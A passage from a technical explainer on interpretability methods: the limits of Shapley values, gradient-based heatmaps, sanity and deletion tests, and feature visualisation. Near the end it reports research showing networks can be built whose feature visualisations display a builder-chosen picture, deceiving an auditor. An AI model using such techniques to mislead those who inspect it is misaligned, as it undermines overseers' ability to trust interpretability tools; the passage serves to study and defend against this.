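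Some of these cases are also less serious than they sound. In the medical tree, the zone where one patient lived was relevant but had a Shapley value of 0. Changing the zone could change the tree's output only if three symptoms (neck stiffness, vomiting and petechiae, which are small bleeding spots) changed too. A doctor who ignored the zone because of its score would hardly have been misled.

### An answer to a different question

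A defender of Shapley values can say that the scores are correct as a measure of how far learning a feature's value moves the expected output. Suppose someone has to guess the surcharge of a customer they know nothing about. Their best guess is 0.75 points, and it rises to 1.25 when they learn about the missed payments. Missed payments are evidence of a high surcharge, even though they don't affect this customer's surcharge.

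In the medical tree, for example, one patient's lack of petechiae scored −0.143 although it was irrelevant to the output. In other patients, petechiae alone guarantee the output this patient received. Their absence is therefore evidence against that output, and the negative score is a reasonable measure of that evidence.

Huang and Marques-Silva discuss and reject this defence. If a decisive feature can get zero and a useless one the highest score, they can't think of any meaning for the scores that would not mislead a decision-maker. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. In their view, the counterexamples disprove this claim for any ordinary sense of "influence".

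That quotation is ambiguous. Missed payments influence the network's outputs for customers off the plan, so the score of 1/4 does not violate the null-player axiom. But they have no influence on what this customer pays as long as she stays on the plan. The defence therefore justifies the number but not its usual label, "contribution to your surcharge". The plan's score of zero is also easy to misread, even as an answer to the guesser's question. Learning her plan moves the guess by a quarter of a point whether the guesser learns it before or after her missed payments, and the score is zero only because the two movements are in opposite directions and cancel.

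Some researchers instead defend SHAP by pointing to its results. The 2026 overview quotes work that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in scientific discoveries and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. Whether a discovery needs reassessment depends on how researchers used the scores. If SHAP only suggested a gene to test and a laboratory experiment confirmed its effect, the conclusion doesn't depend on the score.

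### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues compute their corrected scores by applying Shapley's formula to their value function, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. For the flat-rate customer, the plan is worth 1 alone or together with the missed payments, and the missed payments alone are worth 0. The corrected scores are therefore 1 for the plan and 0 for the missed payments. The idea comes from a measure of voting power that Shapley and Shubik proposed in 1954, in which a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

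Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so irrelevance can be inferred from a zero score. But the scores lose other information. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the risk up or down. They also ignore near-guarantees, so a coalition that leads to refusal for 99.9% of possible inputs has a value of zero. If the output is a number such as 0.794, somebody has to decide how large a change counts as a different output. If the output is a refusal, the bank's cut-off of 0.6 already determines what counts as different.

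Corrected scores are also hard to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, ordinary Shapley values are quick to calculate but the corrected ones are NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate them from a sample of inputs. A coalition counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches it gets the same output as the case being explained. They acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. With many features, few sampled inputs will match even a small coalition, so a coalition may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

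The two kinds of score can rank features very differently. The 2026 overview compares the top five features using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.84 for a four-feature data set about irises, 0.37 for Adult Income, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is true of the larger data sets but not of the iris data. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, since the scores measure different things and the corrected ones are estimates from a sample.

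Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to replace the model's output with 1 if it equals the output being explained and 0 if it doesn't, then run SHAP as usual. The surcharges of −0.5 and 1.5 both become 0, so their sizes no longer matter, and the scores for the flat-rate customer are 1/2 for the plan and 0 for the missed payments. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. But the modification isn't guaranteed to work, because models with only two outputs can have the same problem.

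### The impossibility theorem

A counterexample shows that an inference fails for some model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so the scores add up to the model's output minus its average over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were explained alone.

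Shapley values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for making heatmaps.

The theorem treats reading a chart as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attribution for one case and chooses between two claims about the model's behaviour near it. For an applicant who earns €2,100 a month, the null hypothesis might be that her score falls as her income rises from €1,900 to €2,300, and the alternative that it rises. The user can apply any rule to the chart, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the income bar is positive".

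Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each by the model on which her rule does worst. Somebody who ignores the chart and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which always add up to 1. The theorem states that for every rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

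specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This requires two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. A single past applicant with a different income may be enough. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple bends elsewhere. Networks of rectified linear units of reasonable size satisfy this.

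The proof uses the same weakness as the surcharge example. Suppose a score depends only on income. By completeness, the income bar is the applicant's score minus the average score of past applicants. Take two networks that both give her a score of 0.8, but suppose that around her income, the score rises with income in one network and falls in the other. We can change the scores at incomes above €3,000 so that the average is 0.6 for both networks. The income bar is then 0.2 in both cases, so no rule applied to the chart can tell the networks apart. By linearity, the same construction works when the chart has other features, which these networks ignore.

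The theorem shows that users need some further knowledge of the network, or of how training shapes it, before they can count on doing better than chance, not that they always do as badly as chance. It covers only one chart at a time. In the income example, each applicant's bar is her score minus the same average, so a developer who plotted thousands of bars against income could recover the shape of the whole curve.

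Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result with a different test in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP and Anchors are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactual explanations are not informative if it could be any differentiable function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. However, their standard concerns knowledge of the whole function. An applicant who learns that an income of €2,900 would have led to approval knows something useful, even if the set of possible functions remains as complex.

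### Beyond the worst case

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it requires the user's rule to work for every model, including strange ones that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues answer with a calculation of how often the sign of a score is wrong on average. They consider models of the form

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where n is fixed and a is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and ask whether the sign of the Shapley value at x = 1 matches the slope there.

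When n = 2, the model's output is ax² − x. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average output over the baseline is 0.64a, so the Shapley value at x = 1 is (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1. The slope there is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, the Shapley value is negative although the output rises with x. This happens for about 31% of the models, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for their family of models. The result depends heavily on the baseline, because if it were always 0.8, the Shapley value would have the wrong sign for only about 2% of the models.

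They also tested attributions on eight data sets, consisting of five tables (including one of credit applications) and three sets of images. For each, they trained ten networks and explained twenty test cases per network. One task was to tell from the attribution whether raising a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the case, such as LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images, where each pixel counted as a feature.

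The task about raising a feature was somewhat unfair to SHAP. The test took a higher score as evidence that raising the feature would increase the output, but the linear case shows that this reading is wrong for anyone below the average. A user who took the average into account might have done better. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because every case is then on the same side of the baseline. But SHAP also did poorly on the sensitivity task, where this objection doesn't apply because the task used only the size of the scores.

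Bilodeau and colleagues found similar results when they changed features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range. These experiments are fairly good evidence that a single chart is a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature, even when the change is large.

### Running the network again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether income affects the applicant's score between €2,100 and €2,500, the bank can enter many incomes from that range, leave the rest of her file unchanged and compare the scores. If the score changes, income affects it, but if it never changes, the bank may still have missed a narrower range where income does affect it.

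The risk of missing a change depends on how fast the output can change. Let δ be the width of the range, ε the smallest change worth detecting, and L the most that the output can change per unit of the feature. With n randomly chosen values, the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it detects a real one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Suppose the score can't change by more than 0.5 over the range, so that Lδ = 0.5, and the bank wants to detect a change of 0.05. Each run then has a 20% chance of detecting it, and the chance that at least one of twenty runs does is about 99%.

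When several features may change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In an example with ten pixels that might form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs for a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. An exact Shapley chart for twenty features takes far more runs, and a small credit network could do 20,000 in seconds, but that many runs of a large language model for one explanation would take a lot of computation. The calculation also needs a value for L, and the limits that developers can prove for a network may be too loose to be useful.

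Rerunning the network with changed inputs shows only the effects of the changes somebody chooses to test. An applicant who doesn't know that the network uses her postcode won't ask for it to be tested, and she usually can't run the network herself. A Shapley chart can help people choose which features to test, as long as they don't rule out the ones with low scores.

### Interactions

A Shapley chart for twenty features has twenty bars, but the value function behind it has over a million values, one for each coalition of features. Two networks can therefore have the same chart even if they combine the features quite differently.

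Two networks can have the same Shapley values for an input but respond differently when its features change. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and one network multiplies them while another averages them. For the input (1, 1), both networks output 1, the average output is 0, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Changing one feature to −1 gives an output of −1 in the multiplying network and 0 in the averaging one. Changing both gives 1 and −1 respectively. Someone who wants the lowest output therefore cannot work out from the Shapley values alone whether to change one feature or both.

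Developers also use the scores to decide which features to remove from a model. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) explains that they typically average the absolute scores of each feature over the data and discard features with small averages. Averaging over many people can reveal that a model uses a feature even if one person's score for it is 0. In the surcharge example, the plan scores 0 for the two kinds of customer with missed payments and 1/2 or −1/2 for the two with clean records, so its average absolute score is 1/4. Taking absolute values stops the scores of different customers from cancelling, but each score is already an average over the orders in which features are added, and positive and negative contributions can cancel within that average.

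### Inferences that hold

If a feature's exact marginal Shapley value is nonzero, the network uses that feature for at least some inputs, because a feature it ignores gets zero. Apart from the values' total, this is the only firm conclusion they support about any network. An auditor who finds a nonzero value for place of birth can therefore conclude that the network uses it, though perhaps only for inputs that no real applicant has. A zero value does not show that the network ignores a feature, as the surcharge example demonstrates.

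Much more follows if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Completeness and linearity then determine every score:

sᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

Suppose the applicant's missed payments add 0.40 to her risk score, a clean record would add 0.10, and the average over past applicants is 0.15. Her bar for missed payments is then 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. A clean record would lower her score by 0.30 whatever her income and debts. Her score would fall from 0.794 to 0.494, and the bank would approve her. The bar for an applicant with a clean record is −0.05, which is also 0.30 lower than hers, so comparing the two charts gives the exact effect of the change.

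Even then, a zero means only that the feature's contribution for this applicant equals its average contribution. Someone with a middling income could have a bar of zero for income in a model that depends on income more than on anything else. The feature with the largest bar would lower the score most if its contribution fell to the average, but another feature might lower it more if the applicant could bring that feature's contribution well below the average. In a logistic regression, the sum is the log odds of default, not the probability, so these calculations apply to a chart of log odds.

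The chart can't show whether the model is additive, because the multiplying and averaging networks produce the same bars. The bank can check by changing the applicant's income alone, her missed payments alone, and then both together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the two features interact, and the effect of a clean record depends on her income.

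## Heatmaps and synthetic images

A bar chart can show attributions for twenty named features but not for the pixels of a scanned payslip, so software draws those as a heatmap. The heatmap shows which parts of that payslip the network's output was sensitive to. Feature visualisation produces synthetic images that suggest what a unit inside the network responds to in general. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that such images visualise the model overall, not its prediction for a specific input.

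People can easily confuse heatmaps with synthetic images. A synthetic image for a unit that responds to smudged ink doesn't show that a flagged payslip is smudged, or that the unit affected the decision to flag it.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Let S(x) be the network's tampering score for a scan x. The simplest heatmap is the gradient

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

which contains one number for each pixel. The number is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is just the two weights. For a network, the computer gets all the numbers in one backward pass, much as it does in training, except that it continues the calculation back to the pixels.

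The picture also depends on how the software displays the gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) usually drop the sign for photographs, because a white ball on a dark background may have positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, which can leave the map almost entirely black.

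Even then, gradient maps look speckled. The network may really rely on scattered pixels, or the gradient may fluctuate over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues found evidence of fluctuation. They moved in small steps from one image to another that looks identical to a person, and the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way, although the network's label stayed correct. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

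M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps in a random sample of 200 images. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but SmoothGrad's averaging would also smooth the map of a network that relied on scattered pixels, and so hide that reliance.

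### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be zero for a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example with a single input in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a network's tampering score f rises from 0 to 1 as the strength x of a smudge increases from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, making the smudge slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0, even though removing the smudge would reduce the score to 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With a noise level of 0.4, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

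Integrated Gradients instead follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives the smudge a credit of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This is an instance of completeness, which Integrated Gradients shares with Shapley values, so the impossibility theorem discussed earlier applies to both. For an image, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

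The result depends on the baseline. From a baseline of 1.5, the smudge would get 0, because the output is already 1 there. For images, the usual baseline is entirely black. A black pixel doesn't differ from it, so the first factor in the formula is zero and the pixel gets no attribution. If the ink on the payslip is pure black, the heatmap can't colour any printed digit, however the network uses it. A white baseline would allow the digits to be coloured but leave the white paper blank, including any place where a forger has erased something.

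Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also divide the same total differently. Suppose a lender's limit is the smaller of two amounts, min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both are 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to these values. x₁ is the smaller amount all along that line, so it gets the full 1. Shapley's method raises one amount at a time, and the limit rises only when the second one is raised, so averaging over the two orders gives each amount 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

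### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces coarser maps and works with convolutional networks, which for years were the standard for images. These networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter's outputs form a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern appears in the image. Later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones, and their grids are coarser.

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and computes how strongly each affects the score y for a chosen class. To do this, it averages the gradient over all the positions in the map:

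αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

Suppose one feature map responds to blurred edges and has a weight of 0.5 for "tampered", while another responds to evenly spaced print and has a weight of −0.2. Where the maps have values of 3 and 1, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. Where the values are 0 and 4, the total is −0.8, and the heatmap is blank because Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals to show only the regions that support the chosen class. As a result, regions of the payslip that counted as evidence against tampering look the same in a Grad-CAM map as regions that had no effect.

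For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, the grid has only 14 × 14 positions, and the software stretches it over the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, one position covers 16 × 16 pixels, enough for several printed digits.

An advantage of Grad-CAM is that its map changes with the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, an older method, computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each rectified linear unit on the backward pass. Its maps are sharper but look nearly the same for both animals. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from the two methods to combine the detail of Guided Backpropagation with the class selectivity of Grad-CAM.

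### Location without a reason

Suppose a heatmap marks the line on the payslip that states the applicant's net pay. The network may have responded to a digit in the wrong typeface, a slight misalignment, a suspiciously round amount, or traces of image compression around the figures. Any of these could produce the same heatmap. To distinguish them, a developer would have to edit the scan, for example by retyping the same amount in the correct typeface, and run the network again.

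The map also doesn't show how the marked region affected the decision. If the software has dropped the plus and minus signs from the values, colour on the company logo may mean that the logo made the payslip look more genuine. The net pay may matter only because it doesn't equal the gross pay minus the deductions. A heatmap might then colour all three lines without showing that the problem was the arithmetic.

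The applicant can therefore use a heatmap to object that the network relied on an irrelevant part of the document, such as a coffee stain, but it hardly helps her contest a decision that relied on the right part for a bad reason. She could easily think of a reason herself, and the heatmap would look just as convincing with it.

### Randomisation tests

Heatmaps can be evidence about a network only if they vary with it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether its heatmaps changed.

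The model randomisation test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing down to the input, and compares the new heatmap with the original after each step. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps. Another version of the test randomises single layers and leaves the others intact.

The data randomisation test used small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

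The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed as the network's weights became random, and Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. A developer could not use such a map to find a fault in a network, since a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same map.

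The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of the pixels by absolute value was still similar. But the signs changed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at the picture would probably have thought it still explained the network.

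Adebayo and colleagues trace the surviving outlines to two causes. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values leave every zero-valued pixel blank, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradient is random. Convolutional filters also emphasise edges, even without training. Neighbouring units in a uniform area are all on or all off, so the gradient looks the same throughout, but at an edge the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

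Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images in these tests favoured the negative results. When a picture contains only a digit, trained and untrained networks may both respond mainly to the digit, and accurate heatmaps for the two would then look alike. They designed tasks for which the correct heatmap was known and differed from what an untrained network would respond to. In one, each image joined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one, so it passed. The plain gradient also passed.

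*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. The first is that noise raises a method's score. A program that colours pixels at random, without using the network, never produces the same map twice, so it gets an excellent score. Plain gradients are noisy too, and the test can't separate the effect of the noise from sensitivity to the weights. The second problem is that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's activity unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, and an accurate heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past the random weights, and the class scores remain correlated with the original ones.

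Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and compared the effect on the output with the heatmap. Guided Backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. But the argument about upper layers doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is random, as Guided Backpropagation's did in the original experiments. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might, because it also applies to untrained networks. On balance, failing the randomisation tests shows that a map contains little information about the network's training for those images, but passing them proves very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

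Researchers still use them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied the model randomisation test to three networks that classify photographs. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and combines information across them. The table shows the rank correlation between the original heatmap and the one after randomisation, ignoring signs. Zero means no resemblance remained.

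| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | map became constant | 0.13 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Routing Game (new) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

LRP-ε, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards and divides it at each unit in proportion to its inputs' contributions. The 2026 study introduces the Routing Game, which generalises this family of methods. On the transformer, the Routing Game's maps kept more of their original ranking than those of any older method. Part of their resemblance to the original maps may be legitimate, because some of the transformer's attention weights kept their trained values, but this was true for every method tested on the transformer.

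The choice of similarity measure matters as much as it did in 2018. When the same study compared the edges in the maps instead of the ranking of the pixels, KernelSHAP's correlation on VGG-16 was 0.87, apparently a clear failure. The correlation was high because KernelSHAP scores superpixels, whose outlines come from the image and remain when the scores change. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy for a small transformer that produces a heatmap along with its prediction. The maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their highest-scoring tenths of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

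Results for other new methods vary widely. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows maps that gradually turn into noise as the layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, whose maps hardly changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, with correlations of about 0.99 and 1.00. The study cites Binder and colleagues' reservations about the test, and the convolutional layers were intact. However, the last three layers turn the detected patterns into class scores. A map that stays the same when they are random may show what the network detected, but it can't explain why the network chose one label over another.

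### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and keep the network fixed, unlike randomisation tests, which change the network. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes a typical procedure. The deletion test ranks the pixels by attribution, removes the top 5%, runs the network again, and repeats with the next 5% until none are left. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's performance should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with every pixel removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so performance should rise quickly. The area under the performance curve gives a score for the method.

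As with Shapley values, the computer has to replace the parts of the image it removes, for example with grey, black, noise or a blurred copy. The network wasn't trained on such images, so its score may fall because they look strange rather than because information is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of unnatural images, a faulty network and a faulty heatmap, so they relied on axioms.

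In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the same ResNet-50 and changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably, so a researcher could make a favoured method look best by choosing a suitable replacement.

This happens even in a linear model. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, while pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Adding noise of 0.5 changes it by the weight times the noise, which is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The test therefore favours methods that rank B first when pixels are set to zero, and methods that rank A first when noise is added. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, Integrated Gradients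 is among the best methods when pixels are set to zero, and that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when noise is added.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was due to a flaw in the test. The test starts with an image unlike any in the training data, and 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far from normal. The score therefore mostly measures how quickly a method gets the network to process an abnormal image as a normal one. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly normal.

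Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image strange, but none of the usual replacements did both. With most of them, the network still identified an object with high confidence when the whole image consisted of replacement pixels. They instead adapt feature visualisation to synthesise an image for which the units in the network's second-to-last layer are all close to zero, and take the replacement pixels from it. These pixels came closer to meeting both aims but still required a compromise. Another option is to retrain the network on images with the pixels already missing, so that the gaps are no longer unusual inputs, but this tests a different network from the one the bank uses.

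Some studies test heatmaps without removing pixels, by checking whether the heatmap falls within a human-drawn outline of the labelled object. A faithful heatmap can fail this test if the network uses something outside the outline. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the attribution also marked the leaf, which the network may well have used. Larger networks don't consistently produce better results on such tests, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

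*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not hold reliably for transformers. Most of the evidence about heatmaps comes from convolutional networks, so a bank that uses a transformer to check payslips would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

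### Synthesising an image for a unit

The usual technique for feature visualisation is activation maximisation. It uses gradients as well, but to change the image instead of colouring it. The computer starts with random noise and calculates how the activation of the chosen unit would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The aim is to find

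x* = the image x with the largest value of a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, called a regulariser, and λ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the result usually looks like coloured static. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and training has fixed the network's behaviour only for images like those in the training data. Thousands of changes, each too small to see, can add up to a very high activation. The static activates the unit, often more strongly than any photograph does, but a person can't tell from it what the unit responds to on a real payslip.

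Common regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns robust to small movements remain. MACO, the method of *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), instead fixes the amounts of fine and coarse detail at levels typical of photographs and changes only how that detail is arranged.

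Part of the image then comes from the regulariser, which can mislead the viewer. For example, a unit might respond to contrast between two neighbouring pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with an activation of 3p − q. The unit responds most strongly when p is white and q is black. If a smoothness penalty of 2(p − q)² is subtracted from the activation, the best image has p = 1 and q = 0.75. A viewer who sees two light pixels would reasonably conclude that the unit responds to brightness, although a lighter q lowers its activation. Such an error would be hard to notice in real images, because they have far more pixels and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

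### Comparing synthetic and natural images

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. Borowski and colleagues compared this approach with synthetic images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images for a feature map, then judged which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. One came from the photographs with the highest activations and the other from those with the lowest. In the first experiment, ten people did the task with synthetic images, natural images or no reference images. The second had 23 participants, some of whom had experience with convolutional networks or feature visualisation.

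People were more accurate, more confident and faster with the natural images. The groups were small, and the task favoured natural images because both the references and the correct answers were photographs with extreme activations. A participant could choose the photograph that looked more like the references. But most users of feature visualisation want to predict how a unit responds to real photographs, so the advantage matters in practice.

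Predicting how a unit responds when part of a photograph is covered is a harder task. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Both copies show nearly the same scene, so general resemblance to the reference images helps little. Synthetic images improved people's answers somewhat compared with no images, but no more than natural examples did. The MACO study later used the same design with 191 participants and also included a group that saw no reference images. Such a group is essential because people can often guess without references that covering a dog's head will matter more than covering the grass.

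These experiments tested whether synthetic images help people, but Geirhos and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the images are reliable. They built networks that classify photographs normally but whose feature visualisations show whatever picture the builder has chosen, which is possible because synthetic images differ enough from photographs for a network to process them separately. They also found signs of such separate processing in networks that nobody had tampered with, and argued mathematically that feature visualisation can be guaranteed to work only for quite restricted kinds of function. An auditor therefore can't rely on synthetic images from a network whose developer has a reason to deceive her. An honest developer can still use them to suggest what a unit does, as long as she tests the suggestion on real inputs.

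### Units with several meanings

Even a reliable image can be incomplete, because many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Activation maximisation finds one local maximum of the unit's response from each starting point, so a single run may produce something like a cat and give no hint of the cars. Researchers can run it several times and penalise similar results, but they don't know how many maxima there are. The natural images that activate the unit most strongly may include both cats and cars, but they may also all be of one kind.

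One likely reason for such units is that a network has to represent more patterns than it has units, so it spreads each pattern over many units that other patterns also use. Researchers therefore often study features that a second network extracts from the first, as Friedman and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. Each feature is rarely active and ideally corresponds to a single pattern.

For language models, people mostly study these features through natural examples. Activation maximisation is awkward with text because a word can't be adjusted gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. A typical display lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly and colours the words where it is active. It may also list the words that the feature makes more likely in the output, and often includes a short label written by another language model.

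The coloured passages resemble heatmaps, but the colour shows where the feature was active, not which words influenced the model's answer. The strongest examples can also make a feature's meaning seem narrower or neater than it is. For example, a feature whose top passages all mention fraud may also respond weakly to any text about money.

A display should therefore include passages with weak and moderate activation. To check the label, researchers can give it to a person or another model, ask them to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and compare the predictions with the actual activations. This tests only what the feature responds to, so researchers have to change its activation to find out how it affects the output. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature in one of its Claude models that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to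 bring up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the output, but amplifying it far beyond its normal range, like using a synthetic image, puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs may never produce.

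## How developers, domain experts and lay people read explanations

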